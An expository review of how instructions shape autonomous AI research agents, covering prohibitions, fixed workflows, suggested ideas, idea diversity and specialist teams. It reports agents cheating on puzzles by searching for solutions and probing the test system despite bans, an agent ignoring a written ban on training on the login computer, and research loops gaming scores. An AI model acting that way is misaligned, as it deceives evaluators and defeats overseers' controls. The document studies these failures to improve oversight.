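Only the second and third rows measure disobedience, since nobody had told the agents in the first row that they could not search for solutions. The severe prohibition more than halved disobedience compared with the milder one, but the two differ in several ways, so it is unclear whether the threat, the mention of monitoring or the detailed list caused the drop. According to *Every Model Cheats*, the prohibitions did not reduce the number of puzzles that agents solved honestly.

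Eight models still passed at least one puzzle by cheating under the severe prompt, and the cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test system. Kouremetis also reports that a prohibition increased cheating in four models. That finding is fragile because each model attempted each puzzle once per prompt, so a single puzzle changes a model's rate by more than four percentage points. The averages across all models are much more reliable because each is based on 506 attempts.

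*Every Model Cheats* recommends a written prohibition as the first layer of protection, with technical controls to stop what the prohibition doesn't. The agents in these tests could look up solutions only because they had a search tool, and removing it would have stopped those searches however the prohibition was worded. A research agent may need the web to find earlier work, but it is worth testing whether it does. When Chen and colleagues cut off internet access in a sycophancy run and left the agents with the literature survey, they detected no loss in the score.

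## Should the instructions fix the steps of the work?

A ban on using test data limits what an agent may do but leaves it free to decide how to work. Some specifications also prescribe the steps: read the literature, write a plan, run a small test, train the model, record the result, and repeat.

Fixed steps make an agent easier to supervise. If every experiment follows the same stages and leaves the same kind of record, a person can check the work afterwards and compare runs. Fixed steps can also keep a session from stalling. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted research in mathematics and machine learning, warns that an agent may pursue an unproductive direction for too long, especially if the research plan lacks detail. For runs that last hours or days, it calls for clear instructions on scientific rigour, documentation and verification.

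The drawback of fixed steps is that the agent cannot adapt them to each idea. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes this problem in an agent that improves recommender systems, the software that chooses which items to show a user. Its developers first wrote a fixed sequence of reading, checking and repair, but they often had to code another branch to handle a new paper or system. They then let the agent choose its own steps, while the harness kept control of permissions, budgets and output checks. The freer agent sometimes stalled because it kept reading without settling on a proposal, or reopened a broad investigation after a small comment from the reviewer. The developers now require a complete proposal first, and then only the repairs needed for approval.

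### A fixed workflow against none

Wen and colleagues tried their weak-to-strong agents with and without a fixed workflow during development. The workflow was a cycle of six steps: propose ideas, generate plans, write code, run smoke tests (short runs that show whether the code works at all), run the full training, and analyse the results. Agents with this workflow did worse than agents without one, so the main study prescribed no steps.

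Wen and colleagues blame the rigid order of steps. Many ideas depend on an untested premise, such as that the larger model already has clear preferences between two answers. An agent that chooses its own steps can test the premise with a quick experiment and drop the idea if the premise is false. The fixed workflow takes the agent from planning to full training without this check. The smoke test doesn't catch the problem, because code can run even when the idea behind it is wrong.

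A small calculation shows when this matters. Let $F$ be the cost of a full training run, $c$ the cost of testing the premise, and $p$ the probability that the premise holds. Going straight to full training costs $F$ per idea, while testing first costs $c + pF$ on average, so the test pays for itself if

$$c < (1-p)F.$$

Suppose a full run takes two hours, a test takes ten minutes, and one premise in four is true. Testing the premise first cuts the average time per idea from 120 minutes to 40, so the agent can get through three times as many ideas. If nine premises in ten are true, the average is 118 minutes, and testing saves only two minutes per idea. This assumes that the test never rejects a good idea, but a hasty test may well do so.

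The finding comes from development logs. Wen and colleagues describe it as a consistent pattern across many runs but "not validated at full scale", and they give no scores for the comparison. It also concerns only one workflow, and a fixed sequence that tested the premise early might have avoided the problem.

### Seven stages of a fly experiment

The agents in the weak-to-strong study were looking for a method that nobody knew. In much scientific work, though, specialists already know the sequence of steps, and it seems natural to write it down for the agent. Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, tested whether this helps. In the experiments they studied, neuroscientists use light to activate particular neurons in fruit flies, film the flies, and measure how their walking changes. Getting from the video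 to a conclusion requires seven stages of software, each of which takes a specialist hours to months.

Horstmann and colleagues first gave agents each stage as a separate task with its own prompt. They then asked for the whole analysis in one session, using either a minimal or a maximal prompt. Both contained the raw data. The minimal prompt also gave the scientific goal but named no stages, while the maximal prompt included the instructions for all seven stages. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 each made three attempts at every task. The agents developed their programs on a small sample, typically 3 of 44 videos, and the evaluator ran the finished programs on the full set.

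To decide what counts as a pass, Horstmann and colleagues asked whether a scientist would use the agent's program in place of their own. Where correct labels exist, they compare the agent's score with that of a published or expert-written program:

$$S_{\text{agent}} \ge (1-\varepsilon)\, S_{\text{scientist}}.$$

Where no labels exist, each of the agent's outputs $a_i$ has to be close to the scientist's output $s_i$:

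$$\max_i |a_i - s_i| \le \varepsilon.$$

They set the tolerance $\varepsilon$ for each stage together with domain scientists. For stages scored video by video, a full pass also requires at least 95% of the videos to meet the limit. The table gives the main rules and the number of full passes in six attempts, three by each agent:

| Stage | Rule for passing | Alone | Maximal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
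| Body tracking | Tracking accuracy at least equal to the scientist's, with no tolerance | 0 | 0 |
| Registration (common coordinates) | Several limits, such as the arena's centre within 5 pixels and its radius within 2.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Keypoint tracking (21 points per fly) | Average error at most 1.5 times the scientist's | 6 | 1 |
| Behaviour features | Average error in each standard feature at most 0.01 standard deviations | 6 | 1* |
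| Walking classification | Balanced accuracy at least 95% of the scientist's | 5 | 3 |
| Gait segmentation (leg on or off the ground) | Agreement with the scientist's output at least 95% of the scientist's own agreement with manual labels | 0 | 0* |
| Statistical comparison | Same verdict for all ten fly lines at three significance levels, or a p-value within 10% | 4 | 0 |

\* Scored after Horstmann and colleagues replaced the agent's body tracking with correct data.

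The results don't depend much on the exact tolerances. Doubling them left 92% of all pass-or-fail verdicts unchanged, and halving them left 88% unchanged.

Neither of the long prompts worked, and no agent passed the final stage in 12 attempts. Claude Code was right on 47% of the fly lines with either prompt, while Codex was right on 23% with the minimal prompt and 30% with the maximal one. These figures overstate the agents' performance, because the agents found only one of the 48 significant effects they could have found. With the minimal prompt, agents merged or skipped stages, and the most extensive merging gave the worst score. But agents that knew every stage did no better at the end, so finding the right sequence was not the main obstacle.

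Keypoint tracking shows the obstacle most clearly. The number of passes fell from six in the separate task to one in the long session, even though the instructions were the same and errors from earlier stages could not affect the score. In the long session, Claude Code trained its keypoint models for less time, and Codex left out a standard technique that it had used every time in the separate task. Nearly half of the keypoint and walking models did not follow the file interface stated in the prompt, so the evaluator couldn't score them. Horstmann and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of managing long instructions and sustaining attention over a long task.

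A list of steps is therefore a weak substitute for giving each step its own session and check. But splitting up the work would not have made this analysis succeed, because neither agent passed body tracking or gait segmentation even as separate tasks.

### Too much detail and too little

Horstmann and colleagues revised their prompts repeatedly, and their notes show that a prompt can prescribe too much or too little. A prompt is over-prescriptive if it describes a particular solution instead of the problem. Their early prompt for gait segmentation, written with a domain expert, described the expert's own algorithm, which applies thresholds to each leg, and agents stuck to similar rules of thumb. After Horstmann and colleagues removed the description, the solutions became more varied, and some agents trained models instead. However, Claude Code and Codex still failed the stage, as the table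 shows.

Detail that looks harmless can also distract agents. The body-tracking prompt originally explained every helper file for reading the unusual video format, though agents needed only one, and they spent much of their effort studying the format instead of tracking flies. The registration prompt required agents to list new trajectories in a certain order, which served only to make grading easier. Horstmann and colleagues dropped the requirement and wrote an evaluator that matches trajectories in any order.

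Other prompts left out something the agent could not guess. A video of $n$ frames gives only $n-1$ frame-to-frame speeds, and agents handled the missing value in different ways until the prompt stated the expected length. In the statistical comparison, agents pooled the data differently because the prompt didn't define a sample. Some of their choices were valid, but the differences made the answers impossible to compare. To check for both errors, a prompt's writer can ask whether two competent people could read the prompt differently and get different answers, and whether removing a sentence would change what counts as correct.

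Repeated failure by several agents can also mean the specification is wrong. Horstmann and colleagues traced some failures to flipped coordinates in their reference data. They also found errors in the scientist's feature definitions that reviewers had missed through several rounds of peer review.

The most useful addition was a stated threshold for success. The first keypoint prompt didn't have one, and the agents' models were too inaccurate for the later analysis of leg movements. After Horstmann and colleagues added the error measure and the score needed to pass, agents began to mention the target in their reasoning and check their results against it. In keypoint tracking, every attempt with more than one version improved from first to last, and 9 of 11 submitted their best version. In body tracking, where agents had no labels and no measure, 6 of 8 submitted a version worse than an earlier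 one, and 4 submitted one worse than their first.

The two tasks differ in more than the threshold, since body tracking is harder and has no labelled examples. Horstmann and colleagues also don't report pass rates from before the change. Still, a threshold has an advantage over a list of steps, because the agent can use it to judge when the work is good enough and is free to choose the method.

### Ten weeks of amendments

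In a longer project, people can correct the specification during the work. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) records such corrections. Over about ten weeks, a single agent ran roughly 100 experiments to improve an image classifier, using some 2,400 GPU hours. The agent couldn't simply copy a known recipe, because the classifier had to compare channels (the different features a network extracts from an image), whereas standard designs compare positions in the image. As in autoresearch, the agent changed one thing at a time and kept a change only if accuracy improved.

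Three human-written documents governed the work. The research brief gave the question, the design constraints, the budgets, the measure of success and some example directions. The workflow template set out the cycle for each experiment, the log format and a list of prohibitions, such as training on the login computer. The third document, a one-sentence rule about literature added after the first phase, required the agent to cite a concrete earlier result for every hypothesis or label the hypothesis as its own extrapolation.

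After issuing the brief and the template, Safdar and Saadeldin made these changes:

| When | Amendment |
|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Told the agent to end its turn after submitting a job instead of checking the queue |
| Before phase 1b | Gave it access to literature, introduced the citation rule and permitted changes to the code |
| Before phase 2 | Raised the limit on model size, chose a harder dataset and told the agent to retune the training settings |
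| During phase 2 | Pointed out that progress had stalled and asked for structural changes before further tuning |
| During phase 2 | Required it to read the full log at the start of each session and introduced a summary of its findings |
| Before phase 3 | Required bold structural hypotheses and a check of each one's novelty, and listed five example directions |
| Start of phase 3 | Switched to ImageNet-1K, a much larger set of images, with separate screening and validation runs |

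They ended the project after 18 experiments in phase 3. Their list of interventions is supposed to be complete, but it omits some repairs to the harness that they describe in an appendix. One wrapper program simplified the queue's status messages because the agent had mistaken waiting jobs for running ones. Another blocked training on the login computer after the agent had ignored the written ban. People also spent one to two hours a day watching for such failures, so "autonomous" here means only that the agent made the research decisions.

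The changes before phase 1b had the most visible effect. Until then, 2 of 42 experiments had altered the model's code, and the rest had only changed settings. Afterwards, 16 of 21 altered the code. But the share of accepted experiments only rose from 36% to 38%, and the average gain per accepted change fell from 0.29 to 0.19 percentage points, excluding the first experiment, which added 21 points. Since the agent received the literature, the citation rule and permission to change code at the same time, we can't tell from the record which of them led it to alter the code more often.

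The fixed log has the clearest support of any part of the template. The agent recorded its motivation, its source, the exact change and the expected cost before each experiment, then added the result and its decision afterwards. Safdar and Saadeldin briefly removed this format to save tokens and report that the agent's decisions got worse, though they give no figures. They restored it, and the agent drew on old entries in later proposals.

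The list of directions given before phase 3 also clearly influenced the agent. It suggested stronger spatial compression, low-rank attention (an approximation of the full comparison between channels that needs less computation), sparse attention limited to the strongest connections, a combination of local and global attention, and linear or state-space methods. The agent tried versions of all five. Naming a method in the brief is not always enough, since the agent had earlier passed over sparse and state-space methods that the brief named. This time it also had to propose bold hypotheses and classify their novelty. The larger of the two improvements it found in phase 3, which raised accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91%, was a low-rank design and so came from a family of methods that people had suggested.

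### Why keeping only improvements leads to small steps

Suppose a new design would beat the current one by two points after tuning, but starts one point behind because all the settings suit the old design. A rule that keeps only improvements discards the new design after one experiment, before any tuning. A slightly different learning rate needs no such tuning and is more likely to be kept. Every later idea then builds on that change, because the workflow keeps only one current version and cannot return to an earlier one. Over many rounds, the agent accumulates changes that help immediately, and these tend to be small. One change that the agent kept raised accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, or one image in 10,000.

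The last experiments of phase 3 followed this pattern. After the low-rank design succeeded, the agent tried five variations of it, and all five failed. During this period, the agent called in its notes for a "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but its next proposal was another variation. When it did try a different mechanism, the program crashed, and the repaired version also failed to improve on the current best.

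Safdar and Saadeldin conclude that the workflow caused most of this caution. The logic is sound, but their main evidence is the jump in code changes, and the keep-or-discard rule was the same before and after it. The jump shows that permissions and instructions affect what an agent tries, but not that this rule made the agent cautious. Safdar and Saadeldin also found caution that the rule can't explain. After a bold idea failed, the agent made several safe proposals in a row, even when the instructions allowed another bold one.

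Another problem with judging an experiment only by its score is that the score doesn't show why an idea failed. Wen and colleagues noted this problem with evolutionary search, which selects and alters ideas according to their results. If one bad setting makes training unstable, such a search may abandon the whole direction. An agent that reads the training log can correct the setting and rerun the experiment.

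Even a correct decision to keep a change may not hold later. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent gained 0.68 points on the first dataset by switching off two techniques that blend training images, but gained 0.77 points on the second by turning one of them back on. The agent had carried the old setting over without comment and retested it only after people told it to retune.

Safdar and Saadeldin propose five changes to the workflow:

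- Reserve some experiments for a neglected direction, an earlier version of the model or a combination of two ideas that failed separately.
- Require a new mechanism at regular intervals, however unlikely the agent thinks it is to work.
- Let the agent develop a few competing designs for a fixed number of experiments before choosing between them.
- Record the dataset and model size behind each finding, and retest the most important ones when either changes.
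- Have the agent regularly condense its log into a short summary.

They used only the summary in their own run and offer the other four as hypotheses. One run with one agent on one problem, without a control, can't show that any of them would have produced a better classifier. The FML-bench comparison by Zou and colleagues suggests that extra branches help most once the simple strategy has stalled.

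### Evidence from household tasks

None of these studies varies the instructions while keeping everything else the same over thousands of tasks. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessMinusMinus*, did so, but outside research. Their agents worked in ALFWorld, a text simulation of a home in which an agent might have to heat an egg and put it in the fridge. The tasks fall into six types. Jiang and colleagues wrote one paragraph of guidance for each type and added general guidance. They then ran a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on the same 2,133 tasks with six versions of the instructions, three times each:

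| Instructions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Guidance for the task type, plus general guidance | 65.7% |
| Guidance for the task type only | 62.0% |
| General guidance only | 49.2% |
| Guidance for a different task type, plus general guidance | 48.3% |
| No guidance | 41.7% |
| Meaningless text as long as the full guidance | 41.4% |

The meaningless text did no better than none, so length alone did not help. Specific guidance helped far more than general guidance, but only when it matched the task. Guidance for the wrong type of task was slightly worse than omitting that paragraph. If research agents respond similarly, a detailed procedure copied from a different kind of project will make the instructions longer without improving the work.

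This result may well not apply to research agents. Household tasks have a known solution and end within 50 actions, and a model this small may need help that a frontier model does not. The experiment also compared guidance with no guidance, so it didn't test whether guidance should prescribe steps or describe a goal.

### When each approach has done better

Requirements for each step have worked well where agents without them kept making minor adjustments. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked agents to choose 10,000 training examples for an image-and-text model from a pool of 665,000. With an open prompt, Claude Code averaged 33.7 points over eight benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for a random choice and 33.3 for the best published method they tested. But in a typical run of ten rounds, only two rounds introduced a new kind of selection method.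 Most of the others changed how many examples came from each source.

Offering agents a list of strategies or summaries of relevant papers didn't change this. They still mostly adjusted what they had. Kang and colleagues then required agents in every round to cite an earlier method, turn it into a working policy and adapt it. With this requirement, agents explored new kinds of methods. The best result came from selecting the examples on which the model made the largest errors, then filtering out those that were probably noise. It beat the published methods with a tenth of their data.

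The two instructions constrain different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding of Wen and colleagues. The six-step workflow dictated the order of the work and left no room for a preliminary test. Kang and colleagues specified what each proposal had to contain but let the agent decide which method to adapt.

A fixed order has helped where agents might otherwise skip preparation. *ALPHALAB* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that explores the data and earlier research, then builds and checks its own evaluator, and only then runs experiments. It was tested by training small language models for 20 minutes each, scored in bits per byte, where lower is better. With GPT-5.2, the full system reached 0.970. Without the exploration phase it reached 1.091, which is 12.5% worse. Each figure comes from one run, but five runs of the full system's experimental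 phase ranged from 0.964 to 1.020, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The same range makes the system's advantage over a simple keep-or-revert loop much less certain. The loop scored 1.020, the same as the worst of the system's five runs, and its model calls cost about $50, compared with $150 for the system. Without exploration, the system did worse than the loop, so the preparation seems to have mattered more than the steps that came after it.

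The choice therefore depends on what people already know about the task. If specialists can name the stages and check each result, it makes sense to fix the stages and run them separately, as the single-stage fly tasks suggest. If the agent is looking for an unknown method and most ideas will fail, it needs to be free to test a premise before starting a full run. In either case, a person can require a fixed log, a stated threshold and a complete proposal by a certain point without dictating how the agent does the work.

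## Should the instructions say which ideas to try?

A specification can leave the steps to the agent and still influence what it tries. It can give a broad direction, such as filtering the training data, or a specific idea that describes the method. In the weak-to-strong problem, one specific idea is to train the larger model first on the half of the examples that the small model labelled most confidently, and then on all of them. A specification can also omit ideas and let the agent choose.

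Whether to suggest ideas matters most when several agents work in parallel. Agents that run on the same language model and read the same briefing tend to start with similar ideas, and nine agents pursuing one idea may discover little more than one agent would. Broad directions helped a great deal in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study, but specific ideas from researchers made no clear difference in its study of ten alignment failures.

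### Nine agents with directions and nine without

Wen and colleagues gave each agent in one team of nine its own vague research direction and let a second team of nine choose its own directions. The directed team improved much faster and finished with a higher PGR.

To see what the agents were trying, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, including self-training (the model learns from its own predictions), data filtering and ensembles (several models vote). They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the team's ideas at each step. If $p_i$ is the share of agents working in family $i$, the entropy in bits is

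$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

The quantity $2^H$ is easier to picture, because it gives the number of equally popular families that would produce the same entropy:

| How nine agents divide | Entropy | Equivalent number of families |
|---|---|---|
| One in each of nine families | 3.17 bits | 9 |
| Six in one family, one in each of three others | 1.45 bits | 2.7 |
| All nine in one family | 0 bits | 1 |

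The undirected team's entropy fell quickly as its agents converged on a few families of ideas, such as self-training. Wen and colleagues call this entropy collapse. The directed team's ideas stayed varied.

A calculation shows why variety could help. Suppose each of nine families has a one-in-five chance of containing a good method, independently of the others. A team that tries all nine has a $1 - 0.8^9$, or 87%, chance of reaching at least one good family, compared with 20% for a team that stays in one. The calculation leaves out the benefit of nine agents refining the same method, so it applies best when nobody knows which family is promising.

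Agents succeeded in many directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail, and very different methods scored well. One method searched the larger model's internal activity for a pattern that separates true answers from false ones, and reached a PGR of 0.93. Another kept only the examples whose labels fitted the larger model's grouping of similar texts, and reached 0.75. If experts can't predict which directions will work, it is safer to have agents try several than to pick one for them.

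The comparison had only one team per condition, which is an important weakness. The nine agents shared their findings, so they don't count as nine independent tests, and one early discovery could have improved a whole team's results. A second pair of teams might show a smaller gap.

### Ideas written in advance

During development, Wen and colleagues also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before the agents began. Agents working from this pool made much less progress than agents given broad directions.

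Wen and colleagues give two reasons. First, many of the ideas in the pool were concentrated in a few directions, such as self-training. Extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced this imbalance but did not remove it. Second, many ideas sounded principled but failed in practice. An agent that commits to such an idea uses computing time that it could have redirected after the first bad result.

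A person could write a more balanced pool of ideas, so only the second reason is an argument against giving specific ideas at all. Like the finding on fixed workflows, this finding comes from development logs and has no published scores.

### Starting from a researcher's idea

In the study of ten failures, Chen and colleagues used the researchers' 30 ideas as starting points as well as a baseline. They launched 30 new runs, each with one idea, and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction on the same seven failures. The prompt described the idea as "the starting point and the thing to beat, not a cage". Chen and colleagues instructed the agent to implement the researcher's method faithfully, measure it, and then improve on it. The agent could switch to a different mechanism after giving the idea a fair try.

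The two sets of runs reached similar scores. One likely reason is that the human ideas resembled what the agents would have proposed anyway. When Chen and colleagues had language models rate novelty from 1 to 100, the human ideas for sycophancy scored 36 and those for power seeking scored 41, while the agents' winning methods scored 39 and 42. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both centered on training the model to give the same answer with and without pressure.

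Chen and colleagues caution that this does not test whether human ideas help in general. Every run used the shared literature survey, so agents without a researcher's idea could still draw on many human ideas.

They also tested whether several ideas work better than one. On jailbreaks, they ran three types of team seven times each: five agents with no human idea, five agents sharing one idea, and five agents each given a different idea. The average scores were too close to tell the team types apart, though the teams without human ideas scored slightly higher than the others.

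The different ideas widened the search at first. Teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits of entropy, equivalent to about 3.7 families, compared with 1.5 bits for teams sharing one idea. That difference vanished within about 20 methods, and in the second half of the runs all three types of team were near 0.4 bits, or about 1.3 families out of a possible eight.

Five different starting ideas didn't improve the result, but they didn't keep the search varied either, whereas the directions in the weak-to-strong study did. None of these teams had lasting variety, so the experiment can't rule out that it would help on jailbreaks.

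### When agents converge on one method

The agents often converged on similar methods across the ten failures. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods used self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature on each failure. But on two failures, the agents switched partway through to a different training method when it began to score better.

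Chen and colleagues conclude that the breadth of the search did not correlate with performance. Averaged over the ten runs, variety stayed near half its maximum and declined slightly, while the best score kept rising. This is weak evidence, because the best score so far can never fall and would rise under almost any pattern of variety. The same curves don't show that variety helped, either. The teams earned about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the run, before much of the narrowing, but most searches make their largest gains early. Comparing varied and narrow teams on the same failure would be a better test.

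The agents working on sycophancy may have converged because they had found what works. Chen and colleagues repeated that search with some methods forbidden. The best method closed 4.5% of the gap using only ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers. Adding a form of self-distillation raised this to 18.7%, and lifting all restrictions raised it to 26.4%. Forcing agents away from self-distillation for the sake of variety would probably have made the results worse overall.

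Convergence is harmful when agents settle on changes that raise the score without improving the system. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) describes research loops that narrow to a few kinds of edit because those edits reliably raise the score. Entropy is low whether convergence is harmful or useful, but a held-out test can distinguish the two.

### Requiring novelty

For sycophancy and power seeking, Chen and colleagues ran another search in which an agent could train a method only if Claude Sonnet 5 scored it above 60 out of 100 for how surprising it was. The judge searched the web for earlier work and assessed whether a researcher would predictably have come up with the method. A rejection used up one turn, but the agent could try again any number of times.

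| | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the winner, without the requirement | 39 | 42 |
| Novelty of the winner, with the requirement | 64 | 66 |
| Score on the optimised benchmarks | higher with the requirement | about equal |
| Safety in the Petri audit | worse with the requirement | much better with the requirement |

The rise in novelty is partly a product of the setup, because Sonnet 5 was also one of the three models that rated the winners. The audit results are more informative. On sycophancy, the novel method beat the usual one on the benchmarks, but in the audit it was barely safer than the untrained model. These results show that a novelty requirement can lead agents to good methods they would otherwise miss, but there was only one run per failure, too few to show how often this happens. A person could require novelty from a few agents and leave the rest unrestricted.

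### Why the two Anthropic studies differ

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Weak-to-strong | Ten failures | Has anyone tested this difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | No |
| Guidance | broad directions | specific human ideas | Partly, in the weak-to-strong development runs |
| Shared literature survey | no | yes | Its effect on the score, in single runs |
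| Shared forum | yes | yes | Its effect on the score, in single runs |
| Comparison | one team per condition | 30 runs, or 7 teams, per condition | No |

Of the possible explanations for the different results, the kind of guidance has the most direct evidence. In the weak-to-strong study, broad directions worked much better than specific ideas on the same problem. But Claude wrote those specific ideas, whereas people wrote the ones in the study of ten failures. Nobody has given broad directions to agents working on the ten failures, which would test whether the guidance or the problem made the difference.

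The forum alone cannot explain the disagreement, because both studies had one. It could still contribute to convergence, since an agent that reads about a teammate's success has good reason to copy it. The survey is a more plausible cause of the disagreement. If all five agents read the same account of what has worked before, assigning them different starting ideas may matter little.

Chen and colleagues removed these parts of the harness in separate sycophancy runs and recorded the best score over the first 150 methods:

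| Condition | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Forum, survey and internet | 23.3% |
| No forum | 17.1% |
| No internet, but with the survey | 29.4% |
| No internet and no survey | 20.7% |

Scores were almost nine points higher with the survey, about six higher with the forum and six higher without the internet. These differences may be noise, because each figure comes from a single run, and Chen and colleagues state that repeated runs of the same condition differed by more. It is also hard to see why losing access to information would help that much. The comparison covers only scores, so it doesn't show whether the forum or the survey made the ideas more alike.

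*Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on shared reading, although it generated ideas without running experiments. The study collected 45,000 ideas from ten open models on 15 machine-learning topics. It gave the models either no papers or sets of eight, chosen in one of five ways. Ideas based on the same set were 5.6% to 17.9% less varied than ideas written without papers. For four of the five selection methods, ideas pooled from different sets were 10.2% to 18.1% more varied than ideas written without papers.

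This is evidence that the survey is one cause of convergence, and that giving each agent different papers to read may help. But the benefit may depend on the model. Wang and colleagues compared models from 2025 with their 2026 successors. Without papers, the newer models produced more varied ideas than the older ones, and giving them papers no longer added variety on average.

The model could also matter because a weaker agent may gain more from being told what to try. In *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), an agent working on machine-learning tasks could ask a second model for ideas. Training that second model to give better ideas raised the score from 53.2 to 58.4. These were older, smaller models, and the ideas came when the agent asked for help. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 are much closer in ability, so the model is probably not the main reason the two studies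 disagree.

The difference between the problems may matter more. Known methods worked poorly on the weak-to-strong task, but for the ten failures, the agents could start from published methods that already worked to some degree. Directions are more valuable when known methods work poorly, because the agents' default choice is less likely to be a good one. This explanation fits the results, but neither study tested it.

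### Changing only the variety

More varied runs often score higher, but the reason is hard to establish. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Meta, analysed 11,000 runs on MLE-bench, a set of 75 tasks from the machine-learning competition site Kaggle. It used entropy to measure the variety of model types that an agent planned to try in its first five ideas. Variety correlated with the share of attempts that won a medal ($r = 0.57$). However, the runs formed two clusters, one with stronger language models and one with weaker ones. Stronger models may simply produce both better code and more varied ideas.

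*Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026) has the same problem. In its 28 runs of quantitative finance research, rounds with more varied ideas tended to have higher scores, but the most varied ideas came from two models. Zou and colleagues avoided this problem in an early version of FML-bench by comparing agents that used the same language model. Agents that explored more widely still tended to do better, but the agents also differed in how they searched.

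Audran-Reiss and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that changed the prompt and kept the model, DeepSeek R1, the same. The normal prompt asked for a different approach each time and for ideas of increasing complexity. The altered prompt dropped both requests and asked for similar ideas. They tested two search strategies on 22 tasks, with ten runs per task:

| Search strategy | Medal rate, normal prompt | Medal rate, similar ideas |
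|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 45.5% | 38.6% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 47.0% | 38.6% |

The altered prompt did reduce variety. Agents tried at most two model types in their first five ideas on 70% of tasks, up from 40%.

About half of the loss in medals came from two tasks that involved converting written text to its spoken form. Agents with the altered prompt kept trying to use the same language model, T5, and ran out of time. Agents with the normal prompt sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other ideas to fall back on. Much of the benefit of variety therefore came from giving agents something else to try when they could not implement an idea. Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect this benefit to shrink as agents get better at coding, although variety might still help them find better methods.

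The experiment shows that asking for similar ideas does harm, but not that asking for more variety than usual would help. Removing the request for increasing complexity may also have lowered the scores, independently of variety.

A harness can also widen the search without suggesting any ideas. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) describes agents that get stuck in "idea basins", where more computing time brings little improvement. Its remedy is to periodically copy the agent's files into several parallel branches, each with an empty conversation history. After a fixed period, the agent continues from the branch with the highest score. On thirteen long tasks, this did better than a single continuous run with the same compute. An agent's own history may help keep it on one idea, though the method also benefits from picking the best of several branches.

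### Teams of specialists

An assigned specialty is a broad direction that lasts for the whole run. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* compared four ways of organising agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.7. The agents tried to improve a small language model that had to fit into 16 megabytes and train within ten minutes on eight graphics processors. The ten specialists each had one part of the training program, such as the architecture, the optimizer or the loss function. Their prompts stated what each should work on, what to leave to others, and how large its changes should be. For example, the architecture specialist's prompt warned that a plan to "change one number" probably belonged to another role.

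Each team had 200 trials. The starting score was 1.0810 bits per byte, and lower is better. The last column is the equivalent number of equally common ideas, calculated from entropy as before:

| Team | Final score | Improvements found | Distinct ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten specialists | 1.0731 | 16 | 135 |
| Ten agents with identical prompts | 1.0745 | 10 | 41 |
| One generalist | 1.0754 | 14 | 62 |
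| Ten specialists without a record of earlier trials | 1.0774 | 3 | 122 |

The specialists who could see earlier trials did best, and their ideas were more than three times as varied as those of the ten identical agents. Variety alone does not explain the ranking, because specialists who could not see earlier trials had almost as many distinct ideas and scored worst, while the identical agents had the fewest and came second. A record of what the team had already tried seems to have mattered more than the specialties.

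The specialists also wasted fewer trials. They exceeded the evaluation time limit in 19.0% of trials, compared with 59.0% for the identical agents and 61.5% for the specialists without a record. The generalist lost 32 trials to crashes caused by variations of one idea.

Each team ran only once, so the smaller differences in score may be due to chance. The specialists' prompts also gave more than a direction, since they described which kinds of change had worked before. The count of distinct ideas also has a weakness, because it groups proposals by their wording, and an architecture specialist and an optimizer specialist use different words even when their ideas are equally conventional.

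Assigning roles can instead reduce the variety of proposals when agents have to agree on a shared one. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents discuss a topic and write a research proposal together. Groups of agents playing early-career researchers with no leader scored 8.08 on an estimate of the number of distinct proposals, while groups playing experts from different fields scored 4.65. The experts' proposals were rated somewhat higher for quality, at 8.50 against 7.88 out of 10. Enlarging the groups from three agents to seven raised the estimated number of distinct proposals only from about 3.1 to 3.3.

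When all agents in a group had equal standing, senior personas produced more varied proposals than junior ones, so expertise alone did not reduce variety. *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025) also found that a wider mix of personas made the ideas more varied. Neither study ran the proposed experiments, so neither shows whether the more varied ideas would have led to better results.

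The most likely reason for the contrast with the specialist teams is how the agents worked together. Chen, Tong and colleagues had agents negotiate a single text, and they attribute most of the narrowing to how agents influence one another. The specialists never had to agree, because each submitted its own changes and the evaluator decided which to keep. A person who assigns specialties can preserve this independence by letting agents read each other's results without requiring them to agree on a joint plan.

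## What do agents do when the goal is incomplete or cannot be met?

Leaving ideas out of a specification lets the agent find its own, but other omissions produce results that nobody wanted. A goal is under-specified when a result its author would reject still satisfies it. The specification may omit a choice that affects the answer, which an extra sentence can settle. The agent may also be able to raise the score without serving its purpose, and closing that loophole usually requires a change to the harness. A separate problem is a task with no honest solution, for instance because the data file is empty. The agent then needs an acceptable way to report that the task is impossible.

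### A choice that nobody wrote down

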